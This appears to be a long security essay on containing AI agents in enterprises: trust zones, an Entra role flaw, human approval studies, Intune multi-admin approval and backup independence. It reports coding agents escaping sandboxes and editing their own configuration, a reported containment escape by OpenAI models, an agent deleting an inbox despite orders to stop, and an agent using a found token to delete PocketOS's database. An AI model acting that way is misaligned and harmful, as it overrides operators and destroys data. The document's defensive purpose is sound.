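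In one demonstration, the researcher played an attacker who had taken over a blueprint owner's account. One of the blueprint's agents had permission to assign roles, and the researcher used that agent to make the owner a Global Administrator. A junior developer who owned this blueprint would therefore have a route to the control plane without appearing on any list of administrators.

The people who configure an agent therefore belong in a zone at least as trusted as the most powerful thing the agent can control. That zone is the management plane for the laptop-update agent and the control plane for an agent that can reset a directory administrator's password. The same applies to the tools these people use, including the agent's blueprint, its instruction files, the list of tools it may call and the store for its secrets. The policy engine and the service that issues the agent's tokens belong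 in the control plane because they control what every agent may do.

Microsoft describes privileged access as the only administrative path to the control plane, so anyone who configures a powerful agent should use an administrative account and a dedicated device, and read email elsewhere. Agents may themselves hold the AI Administrator role, which would presumably let them reconfigure other agents and thereby reach everything those agents control.

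### Arrows that designers miss

Zone diagrams usually show network connections and assigned roles. Agents also gain control through the things they write, which may appear on neither.

Suppose the directory administrator asks the operations agent for a script to remove old accounts, then runs it in her own session. The script runs with all her permissions, even though the agent itself has gained none. As Microsoft noted in an old list of security laws, anyone who runs a program lets it do whatever they can do themselves. In the graph, running the script adds an arrow from the agent to the administrator. If the company had already removed the arrow from the pipeline to the synchronisation server, the agent's count would go from one back to four, because the administrator can also control that server. Running the script under an account that can only remove the listed accounts would avoid this.

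Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* explains that an attacker who controls a device can impersonate its users or steal their credentials. An agent with wide access to the workstation it's installed on may be able to do the same without a script, even if the company has never given it the administrator's token.

Build pipelines create arrows because teams share them to save work. If one pipeline builds both the canteen menu and the synchronisation server's updates, anyone who can change the menu's build scripts may be able to interfere with the server. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026), a digest from the monitoring company Datadog, mentions cloud credentials that leaked out of automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub. It also covers a self-spreading attack through npm, a public library of software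 packages. The packages in that attack had valid provenance, so a record of where a package came from does not establish that it is safe.

Configuration files are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary project files. Maher describes Datadog research that found a project's configuration could influence Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the user typed a prompt. If an agent can edit the file that determines which tools it loads, it can change its own limits, and the change remains after the task ends. An administrator who opens the project a week later may start an agent that has both the altered settings and her much wider permissions.

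Anyone who can read a file containing a secret gains access to whatever that secret opens. An auditor who checks only roles and group memberships will miss this path. Petri's *Ransomware Group Uses Stolen Microsoft Entra ID Credentials* reports that in an earlier campaign, which apparently involved no AI, Storm-0501 extracted the synchronisation accounts' credentials in plain text from the servers that used them.

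### Trusted software outside the sandbox

Companies often run coding agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can use. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways around the sandboxes or other boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something inside the sandbox that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

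A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to contain the agent, because it has to let out the files the developer wants, and the developer's other programs then open them with the developer's full permissions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that three vendors had issued patches and that Google had downgraded its two findings. A patch can close one such path, but a new extension on the developer's computer may open another.

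Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, which did this research, argued in an SC Media column that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. He was commenting on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped containment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but his argument follows from the graph, which has an arrow from an agent to any program that acts on a file the agent can write.

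Even mature designs can contain hidden paths to administrators. Google Cloud described a customer that followed Microsoft's enterprise access model and gave its administrators dedicated workstations. The company managed those workstations through Intune, and some programs had permission to change Intune's settings. Anyone who controlled one of those programs could use it to reach the workstations. Google Cloud did not mention AI, but an agent with the same permission could reach them too.

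TROOPERS's *Tier Breakers*, a 2026 conference talk on cloud-managed workstations for administrators, covers similar gaps, including some that no available setting can fully close. Companies also struggle to track all of these paths. Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability* lists the difficulty of visualising security dependencies, especially as they change, among the reasons defences fail.

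### The Agent ID Administrator flaw

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role to let someone manage an organisation's agent identities without having power over other programs. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, published in April 2026 by the identity security company Silverfort, showed that the role's powers extended well beyond agent identities.

The problem arose because Microsoft built agent identities on service principals, the existing type of identity for any program that signs in to Entra. The new role let its holder change who owned an agent's identity. Silverfort thinks the check on this action failed to distinguish agents from other service principals. Someone with the role could take ownership of an unrelated program's identity, add a credential and sign in as that program.

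The access a person gained depended on which program they took over. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only the Agent ID Administrator role took over a service principal that was a Global Administrator. In the graph, the flaw added arrows from a role meant for agents to almost every program in the tenant, and through the most powerful program to everything else. Application objects, a related type, were unaffected because Entra blocked the same ownership change on them.

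Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and had deployed a fix everywhere by 9 April. Holders of the role can no longer change the owners of service principals that do not belong to agents. The documentation marked the role as privileged but Entra's administration pages did not, so an administrator who relied on those pages might have assigned it with less care. Microsoft agreed to correct the pages.

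Among Silverfort's customers, about 99 per cent of tenants had at least one privileged service principal. A little more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. Nearly all the tenants therefore had an attractive target, and many already had agents to administer. The figures do not show how many tenants were exposed, because exploiting the flaw also required someone to hold the new role, which was not yet widely used. Silverfort's customers may also differ from other organisations, and its account mentions no attacks that used the flaw.

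The fix restored the intended boundary, but the role remains powerful within it. In demonstrations from late May, after the fix, Compass's researcher could still use the role to change the credentials of agent blueprints. If any agent has dangerous permissions, anyone with this role can use them.

### What zones cost

Separate zones require duplicate accounts and often duplicate equipment. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* recommends that administrators use separate accounts, devices and workflows for privileged tasks. Six administrators who each work in three zones would need 18 accounts, and somebody has to review them and close them when staff leave. But Microsoft said of its own systems that one persistent identity used everywhere can give an intruder access to every environment.

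Confining an agent to one zone also makes it less useful. If an outage involves an application, the network and the identity provider, an agent in the application's zone may see only the application's part of the problem. After removing any passwords or tokens, the company can copy logs from the more trusted zones to the agent, so that it can read about those systems without being able to change them. A repair that crosses zones will still need a person or a second agent, and will take longer.

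Microsoft warns that overly strict security drives people outside the approved systems, and it advises against brittle or overly complex designs. For example, administrators who have to switch laptops to restart a printer may soon start using their administrator passwords on ordinary laptops to save time.

Most zones weaken through exceptions that seem reasonable at the time. During an outage, an engineer lets the shared pipeline update the synchronisation server for one night, and nobody removes the access afterwards. In the worked example, this single exception raises the agent's count from one back to four. Companies also share equipment to save money. In a post, UgurTGudekli rejects using one well-protected host for administrators of all tiers, because its settings drift over time and whoever administers it can switch off its protections.

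Each exception should therefore have an owner and an expiry date, and the company should recount what each agent can reach before granting one. A large company cannot do this for every arrow, but it can for those that lead into the control plane, which should be few.

### How much does segmentation help?

There is little measured evidence, and most of it concerns network segmentation, which uses firewalls and similar controls to restrict which machines can communicate. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that there is no generally accepted single measure of segmentation. Two of the studies it covers measured a reduction in successful lateral movement, the spread of an intruder from one machine to another, when designers put firewalls between zones. Another found that segmentation added minimal delay and lost no data in transit, but this finding does not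 cover the time staff spend on extra accounts and approvals.

Tyagi and Murugesan applied their calculation to anonymised snapshots of company networks. Removing the connections with the highest weights reduced the estimated blast radius the most. This helps in deciding where to start, but it is partly a product of the method, since the same weights determine the estimate. The result also comes from a model of how intruders spread, and both researchers work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation.

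Older figures from Microsoft's incident responders can't be used to calculate the benefit of stronger controls, because they cover only victims. Tech Newsday's *Cyber hygiene is vital to survive today's attacks, says Microsoft report* relays that weak controls on privileged accounts or on lateral movement contributed to 96 per cent of the ransomware incidents the responders handled. If 96 per cent of companies that escaped attack had equally weak controls, the controls would have made no difference to who became a victim.

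Many network segmentation projects never produce a working set of zones. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026) reports that practitioners consistently describe projects that miss their aims or are abandoned. Its survey covered people with direct experience of failed projects, so it can help explain why projects fail but not how often.

Even good evidence about networks would apply only partly to agents, because many of an agent's connections run through accounts and files. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a chain of services for orders, payments and a ledger. If all the services accept credentials from the same issuer, an intruder who takes over that issuer can reach every one of them, even if each service has its own network segment.

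The case for zones therefore rests mainly on the logic of the graph and on individual incidents such as the Storm-0501 attack. An attacker cannot follow a path that does not exist, but it is uncertain how many paths a company has left out of its graph. Software can find some of them. Compass's free tool EntraFalcon, for example, lists agent blueprints whose owners are outside tier 0. It would not find an administrator who runs the agent's scripts in her own session, so the company would also have to ask its staff how they use the agent.

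## When does human approval add protection?

Zones keep an agent away from systems outside its zone, but the laptop-update agent works inside the management plane, where one wrong command can reach every laptop. Organisations often respond by asking a person to approve the agent's actions. Approval adds protection only if the person stops harmful requests that would otherwise go through, and measurements from 2026 suggest that people often approve them.

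### Which actions deserve a person's approval?

An action's need for human approval depends mainly on whether the company can undo it and how far its effects reach. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, combines both factors in a scale for grading harm. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

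| Action | Can the company undo it? | What does it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one application | Yes, within minutes | That application |
| Erase 3,000 laptops | Only where copies exist | Every laptop in the order |
| Grant a permission | It can withdraw the permission, but not undo its use | Everything the permission opens |
| Shorten the time backups are kept | Only until the first copies expire | All the data in those backups |
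| Change an account's recovery email or phone | Yes, if the owner can still prove who they are | Everything the account can reach |

All of these except the restart should require human approval. The need is obvious for mass deletion, but the last three look like clerical changes to settings. Cutting backup retention from 90 days to one may not destroy anything immediately, but it can make a later deletion permanent. Setting a new recovery contact can give an attacker control of the whole account, as in the Instagram takeovers.

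Approval also has a cost. It is worth requiring when

q × h × L > c

where q is the chance that a request is harmful, h is the chance that the approver stops a harmful one, L is the loss the company could not undo, and c is the cost of interrupting someone. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the approver stops 14 per cent of those, and each decision takes 30 seconds, the company spends about 60 hours of attention for every harmful action it stops. That is cheap if the action would have erased every laptop, and a waste if it would have overwritten a scratch file. Asking more often also tends to lower h.

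### What makes an approval worth having?

The approver has to see the actual command and its target. An agent that has made a mistake or been misled by a support ticket might describe its request as "retire unused laptops" when the command covers every laptop in the company. The system that will run the command should therefore display the command and count the devices it affects.

An approver may learn little even from seeing the exact command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the reports, and automatic approval contributed in 80. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval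 prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Approvers learn more from a preview of the changes to a file.

The approval must also come through a channel the agent cannot write to. If the administrator approves by typing "yes" in a chat window, or by clicking a button in a browser the agent controls, a hijacked agent may be able to supply the approval itself. The administrator could instead confirm on a separate device, with a key the agent cannot use.

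An approver also needs to be free to refuse, with time to read the request, enough knowledge to judge it, and a manager who won't treat a refusal as a delay. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust. It also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies a request. A refusal therefore has to rule out the result as well as the command, or the agent may replace a forbidden deletion with an overwrite. If nobody answers, the action should not go ahead.

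Finally, the system that carries out the action has to enforce the approval rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A mail server that held every deletion until she approved it would not have depended on the model following her instruction. The server should also check that the command it runs is the one she approved, so that the agent cannot change the target afterwards. The rule also has to cover everyone who can start the action, unlike the second approval at AWS, which Kiro's engineers did not need.

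### Two-person approval in Intune

Microsoft Intune has a feature called multi-admin approval that enforces such a rule. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the process, which for an order to erase laptops would go as follows:

1. An administrator requests the erasure and writes a business justification.
2. Intune holds the request and erases nothing.
3. A different administrator, who belongs to the approver group for this kind of action, opens the request and approves or rejects it.
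4. If the second administrator approves, the first one returns and selects "Complete".
5. Intune carries out the order. Its audit log records the request and the approval.

Nobody, not even a Global Administrator, can approve their own request. A request expires after three days without further action. Intune does not notify approvers, so the requester has to contact one directly if a change is urgent. This is inconvenient, but it gives the approver a chance to ask what the change is for.

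The feature can also protect apps, scripts, device settings, Intune's roles and the approval policies themselves. Microsoft cited both mistakes and malicious intent when it extended the feature to erasing devices. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* reports that CISA's alert after the Stryker attack recommended it for device wipes and for changes to apps, scripts, roles and configurations. Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health organisations, advised members in its alert *Best Practices* (2026) to require a second approver for all destructive Intune commands. Microsoft's list of protected resources does not include backup retention or account recovery contacts, so a company needs a similar rule in the systems that hold those settings.

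An agent with its own identity signs in to Intune as an application. Patch My PC, which sells software for keeping applications up to date, says many such automated tools didn't need approval until Microsoft widened the requirement. A company can still exempt a named application, but a second administrator must approve the exemption. Each approval policy covers one kind of resource, so the manufacturer could exempt its laptop-update agent from approval for app changes, letting nightly updates run without waiting for a person, and still require approval before the agent erases anything.

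### How much does a second administrator help?

Take a company with 20 administrator accounts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance that an attacker compromises it in a given year. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2 per cent

and the chance that at least two fall is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 1.7 per cent

The company faces the first risk if any single account can erase the laptops, and the second, which is about eleven times smaller, if erasing them requires two accounts. The true risk with two accounts could be even lower, because the attacker must hold both at the same time and one must belong to an approver.

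Requiring a second approver adds no protection against a compromised administrator who can create or take over an approver's account. In Intune, the approvers are the members of a security group. Anyone who can add an account to that group, or reset a member's password, may be able to request an action from one account and approve it from another. A Global Administrator cannot approve her own request, but she controls the directory that holds the approvers' accounts.

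| Arrangement | Yearly chance that an attacker can act |
|---|---|
| One account is enough | 18.2% |
| The action needs two accounts | 1.7% |
| It needs two, but 5 of the 20 administrators can create an approver | 5.8% |
| It needs two, but any administrator can create an approver | 18.2% |

It is also optimistic to assume that administrator accounts are compromised independently. One forged email can fool several administrators, and an attacker who takes over the identity provider can sign in as all of them. Adding a 1 per cent yearly chance of such a takeover raises the two-account figure from 1.7 to about 2.7 per cent. The administrators who request changes, the help desk and the company's agents should therefore not be able to create approvers, reset approvers' passwords or change who is in the approver group.

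Microsoft warns that requiring approval for role changes can also block the role assignments that approvals depend on, if a company turns on the requirement before setting up the approver group correctly. It recommends deleting that approval policy, correcting the roles and then recreating the policy.

### How carefully do people approve?

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

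Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and might have been more careful with their own company's servers. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

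Developers also report approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands. Of these users, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The figure was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, against 43 per cent among the rest, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more problems and face more prompts. Developers who inspected the exact changes in a file less often approved destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. The sample was not representative of all developers.

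Yan tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved these seven in 96 of 238 cases, or 40 per cent. Twelve of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. All 34 had read a plain description of each action and faced only 18 prompts, so neither technical language nor long exposure can explain many of these approvals.

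Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a 2018 paper by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, measured it over three working weeks. First, 102 students took a quiz on four permissions that meant they should reject a phone app. They then installed apps from a store set up for the study, seeing about five warnings a day. At first they rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55 per cent among those whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76 per cent among those whose warnings changed in appearance. A day without warnings restored some of the lost attention.

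Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. The effect depended on how alike the two looked. A 2025 article with the same main title reports three experiments in which a different appearance or a different way of responding reduced this effect. A request to erase 3,000 laptops should therefore look different from a request to read a file, and should require a different action from the approver, such as typing the number of devices.

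The success rates in these studies differ widely, and the tasks vary too much for a strict comparison. But the students who rejected 87 per cent had memorised what to reject, while Anthropic had not told its testers that it was measuring how they handled dangerous commands. A company that wants useful approvals can at least teach its approvers which few requests should alarm them.

### When agents work faster than people can read

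Requiring human approval is much more practical for mass deletions or changes to backup retention, which a company may need only a few times a month, than for every step an agent takes. An administrator could not judge every command from an agent that sends thousands an hour. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

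For ordinary work, a person can approve a plan rather than each action. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Some may simply want a different design, but they are evidently reading the plans. If the agent writes the plan before it opens any outside material, instructions hidden in that material cannot get into the plan. For the approval to bind the agent, software outside the model must block any step that is not in the plan. However, an agent repairing a fault often cannot plan the later steps until it has seen the results of the earlier ones.

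Limits allow for this uncertainty better. The administrator could approve one named update for 20 test laptops, then for up to 200 laptops an hour until six o'clock, and let the agent choose the order. But Yan found that people are reluctant to set firm limits. A further group of 35 participants wrote standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task requests that came back to them. They blocked fewer out-of-task actions than the people who decided every case, although some of them joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 out-of-task actions they covered. An organisation would probably do better to have specialists set a few firm prohibitions for everyone.

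Automatic checks can take over many of the remaining decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that screening actions by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and few interruptions, but that no product had adopted it. Anthropic's classifier, which became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, is close to this design. It still allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 11 per cent. That miss rate is too high for an action that could erase a company's laptops, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

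### Automatic action that a person can undo

During an attack, waiting for approval can be more dangerous than acting without it. An intruder may spread to other machines while the security team looks for a second administrator. There is a good case for letting an agent contain the attack at once if someone can undo what it does. It could disconnect a laptop from the network, suspend an account or cancel a token. It should not erase the laptop or delete the account without approval, even if it is confident that both belong to the attacker.

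Some commands cannot be fully reversed even though an opposite command exists. Staff can reconnect an order-processing server in a minute, but that does not recover the sales lost while it was offline. Suspending an account is easy to undo unless the account belongs to the only person who can lift suspensions. An attacker might also use false alerts to make the agent lock out the security team.

The company can reduce these risks by capping automatic containment, for example at 20 laptops an hour, and by keeping the accounts that can reverse it out of the agent's reach. It can also make a suspension expire after a set time unless a person confirms it, although a real intruder would then regain access if nobody responded. A delay can give people a chance to stop destructive actions. If Intune waited an hour before sending an approved order to erase 3,000 laptops, an administrator who noticed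 the mistake could still cancel it.

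## Why do recovery systems fail together with what they protect?

If nobody cancels a mistaken order to erase 3,000 laptops, the company has to rebuild them from backups that still exist and that staff can reach. Those backups can be lost or become unreachable at the same time as the laptops, because companies often run backups with the same accounts, tools and sign-in service as the systems they protect.

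### How one account comes to control both

Suppose the manufacturer copies its servers to cloud storage every night. Several parts of this arrangement depend on its identity provider:

- Staff sign in to the backup console with their ordinary accounts, and a directory group determines who may delete copies.
- The copies sit in the same cloud account as the live servers. An administrator of that account can delete the storage without ever opening the backup console.
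- A key service in the same cloud account holds the key that encrypts the copies. Anyone who destroys the key makes them unreadable.
- The scripts that restore a server run in the deployment pipeline, with a token that the identity provider issues.

When backups use the same sign-in service as everything else, anyone who controls the directory administrator's account can reach them too. Companies have sensible reasons for sharing the service. It lets them remove all of a departing employee's access on the same day and require two-factor authentication everywhere.

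The restore scripts are one kind of identity-linked automation, meaning scripts, pipelines, management tools and agents that get their authority from the organisation's ordinary identity provider. An AI agent can gain power over backups for ordinary reasons. A company might ask one to reduce its storage bill, and the agent may find that the largest files nobody has opened for months are old backups. If it has permission to delete files in the cloud account, it can delete the backups without any attacker involved.

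### When restoring needs sign-in and sign-in needs restoring

Backups can also be useless even if they survive. Suppose a faulty update corrupts the manufacturer's identity provider, and the last good copy of its settings is in the backups.

1. The administrator opens the backup console, which sends her to the identity provider to sign in. The identity provider is down.
2. She remembers that the console has a local account for such cases. Its password is in the company's password vault, which also uses the identity provider.
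3. She tries to start the restore script directly. The pipeline asks the identity provider for a token and gets no reply.
4. She decides to phone the backup supplier. The contract number and the recovery plan are on the intranet, behind the same sign-in page.

Some systems cannot start unless others are already running. The company can restart everything from nothing only if it can start each system after all the systems it depends on, which is possible exactly when the dependencies contain no cycle. In this example, restoring the identity provider requires the console, and the console requires the identity provider, so no starting order works.

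Cycles like this stay hidden in normal operation because the systems involved are already running. Restarting one server does not reveal them either. Even a recovery drill can miss them if the administrator still has a valid token from signing in that morning, since she may get into the backup console without contacting the identity provider.

### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook met a circular problem of this kind on 4 October 2021, in an outage that did not involve AI agents. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. A command meant to measure the backbone's capacity instead disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug. Facebook told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add about the tool.

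An automatic safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. A server that loses contact with the data centres stops announcing its location to the rest of the internet, because lost contact usually means its connection is faulty. This time all the servers lost contact and stopped announcing their locations, so nobody could find them even though they were still working.

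Facebook's engineers could not use their normal route into the data centres because it ran over the broken network. The out-of-band access, a separate connection meant for emergencies, was also down, and the company did not explain why. Without DNS, many of the internal tools for investigating outages stopped working. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, where strict physical security delayed them and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify.

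Facebook still had work to do after restoring the connection, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. It had practised gradual restarts in exercises that took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but had never practised losing the entire backbone.

The engineers' account is evidence that repair tools can depend on the thing they repair, but it provides little evidence about identity in particular, because it describes lost connections and names and does not mention a failed sign-in service. The failure of the emergency connection is more worrying, because a company can pay for a second route, believe it is independent, and discover during an outage that it is not. Facebook still thought its strict security was worth the slower recovery, because it expected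 such outages to be rare.

### PocketOS: one token for the database and its backups

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company that rented its servers from Railway. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing it. The agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume, or virtual disk, that held the database.

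The token had the broadest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. The agent used Railway's programming interface, where deleting a volume took effect at once, whereas a customer who deleted one through the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

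Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his own account more than 30 hours after the deletion. It differs from Railway's on what happened to the backups:

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they disappeared with it | The deletion extended to them and made them look unavailable in the dashboard |
| Other copies | The newest recoverable backup was three months old | Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer |
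| Outcome | Data still missing | All data recovered |
| Main fault | No confirmation step and no separation of production from other environments | A token with too much access, and an interface without the 48-hour delay |

Much of the disagreement arises because Crane described what he could see and reach before the recovery, while Railway wrote after it. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as accepting some of the blame, which seems fair, since the company changed its interface to delay such deletions by 48 hours.

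Railway's off-site copy is the most likely source of the recovered data, but Railway has not confirmed this. Abdelwahab describes the off-site backups and reports a full recovery, but does not directly say that the recovery used them. He also says that Railway now delays deleting customers' backups, which suggests that the old interface did start deleting them. On Railway's user forum, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer took his post to mean that Railway had used the disaster backups. A reply attributed the recovery to "a snapshot" without saying where Railway had kept it.

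If that is right, PocketOS recovered because its own token could not reach one copy. Railway's *Backups* documentation describes backups that customers can create, restore and delete. Anything that obtains a customer's full authority may be able to delete those too. PocketOS could neither delete nor restore the disaster backups, so it had to wait for Railway's staff.

The forum thread also shows why a customer should not count on such a rescue. The person who started it had deleted data with a command inside the database, which left the volume intact, and asked for the same help. They were told that this was a very different scenario, because Railway's safeguards had covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent with a database password can cause the same loss as one with a hosting token, but the provider may have no copy to restore. The new delay may also be too short over a weekend,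 since a deletion on Friday evening becomes permanent on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

### Stryker: the tool that manages laptops erased them

The attack on Stryker on 11 March 2026 was far larger. Neither the company nor CISA has mentioned an AI agent in connection with it, so it is relevant here only as a case of shared administrative authority. Anonymous sources told reporters that the attacker had used Intune. Stryker (2026) confirmed this in a letter of 16 March and said that the wipe had left laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers inoperable. Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert that CISA issued two days later.

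The evidence on how the attackers got into Intune is weaker. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* reports that an unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had used the compromised Intune account to create a new Global Administrator. If so, disabling the compromised account would not have locked them out.

Published counts of the damage also differ. McCann (2026) reports in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* that a group called Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems. BleepingComputer's source put the total at almost 80,000 devices. In Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Kevin Lobo mentions 40,000 wiped laptops, as well as phones and other computers, which is compatible with a total of 80,000. The attackers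 had a reason to exaggerate, and investigators found no evidence for their claim that they had also taken 50 terabytes of data. Some news reports have still repeated the 200,000 figure as fact.

Stryker wrote in its letter that its teams had to "regain access" as well as remove the intruder, which suggests that the attack had locked at least some of them out. A company would normally use a management service such as Intune to set up replacement laptops quickly, but staff cannot trust that service until they are sure the intruder has gone.

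### How Stryker recovered

According to The Record's *Stryker says malware was involved in recent cyberattack as production lines reopen*, staff rebuilt wiped systems from scratch or restored them from backups made before the known period of compromise. They kept systems off the network until they were restored. Some usable backups therefore survived the attack.

Choosing a clean backup depended on knowing when the intrusion began. Stryker at first reported no sign of malware. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 March, corrected this, stating that the attacker had run commands from a malicious file that hid their activity. The file could not spread by itself, but hidden activity makes it harder to tell which backups are clean. A backup made after the intrusion began can restore the intruder's accounts along with the data.

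Much of what kept Stryker going did not depend on restoring its systems. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) describe sales representatives taking orders by hand while the electronic system was down. Surgical plans for the company's robots could be carried to the hospital on a disc. Many orthopaedic operations went ahead because hospitals already had Stryker's implants in stock, although the company could not record the sales until later.

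Stryker also ran services on Amazon's and Google's clouds, separate from its internal Microsoft systems, and these kept working. One of them, a communication product called Vocera Ease, still relied on Microsoft's Entra ID for sign-in. Stryker reported that the attack did not affect this component but did not explain why. A service can run in a different cloud and still share a sign-in system with a company's other services, so a company that wants independence has to check both hosting and sign-in.

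Lobo told investors that Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks and that its factories were fully operational in the week of 1 April. Stryker's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), filed on 9 April, reported that ordering and distribution were working again and that the incident had a material effect on first-quarter results. Healthcare Dive reported that sales grew 2.6 per cent that quarter, compared with 10 to almost 12 per cent in each quarter of the previous year. Stryker did not disclose how much of the slowdown the attack had caused.

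The business remained disrupted after its systems were working again. After the second quarter, MedTech Dive reported that Lobo expected the order backlog to be manageable only by the end of September, more than six months after the attack. He now said the interruption had lasted almost a month.

### How much protection does sharing remove?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Let p be the chance of losing production in a given year, and suppose the chance of losing the backups is the same. Let b be the fraction of that risk that comes from shared causes, such as a takeover of the identity provider, which destroy both at once. The chance of losing both is then approximately

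P(both) = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

The term bp covers the shared causes. The squared term covers two unrelated failures in the same year, one in each system. With p = 5 per cent, an invented figure, the results are:

| Shared fraction b | Yearly chance of losing both | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 400 years |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | 210 years |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 86 years |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 39 years |
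| 1 | 5% | 20 years |

Compared with no overlap, sharing even a twentieth of the risk nearly doubles the chance of losing both the original data and the backup. Sharing half of it (b = 0.5) makes that loss about ten times as likely. When all of the risk is shared, the backup adds no protection against losing the data, although staff can still use it to recover a file deleted by accident.

Extra backups add little safety when they share a risk, as three backups behind one sign-in page do. With a second backup, the squared term becomes a cube. If nothing is shared, this reduces the chance of total loss from 0.25 to about 0.01 per cent. If half the risk is shared, the chance falls only from 2.56 to 2.50 per cent, because the event that destroys the other copies also destroys the new one.

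A company cannot measure b directly, but it can estimate it by listing what might destroy production. Suppose the 5 per cent consists of 2 points for a stolen administrator account, 1 point for an agent or script with too much access, and 2 points for faults confined to one system. If the administrator's account and the agent can both reach the backups, b is 3/5 and the chance of losing both production and the backups is about 3 per cent. The estimate will be crude but still useful, because making it requires someone to consider whether each cause would also reach the backups.

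### Why an attacker makes it worse

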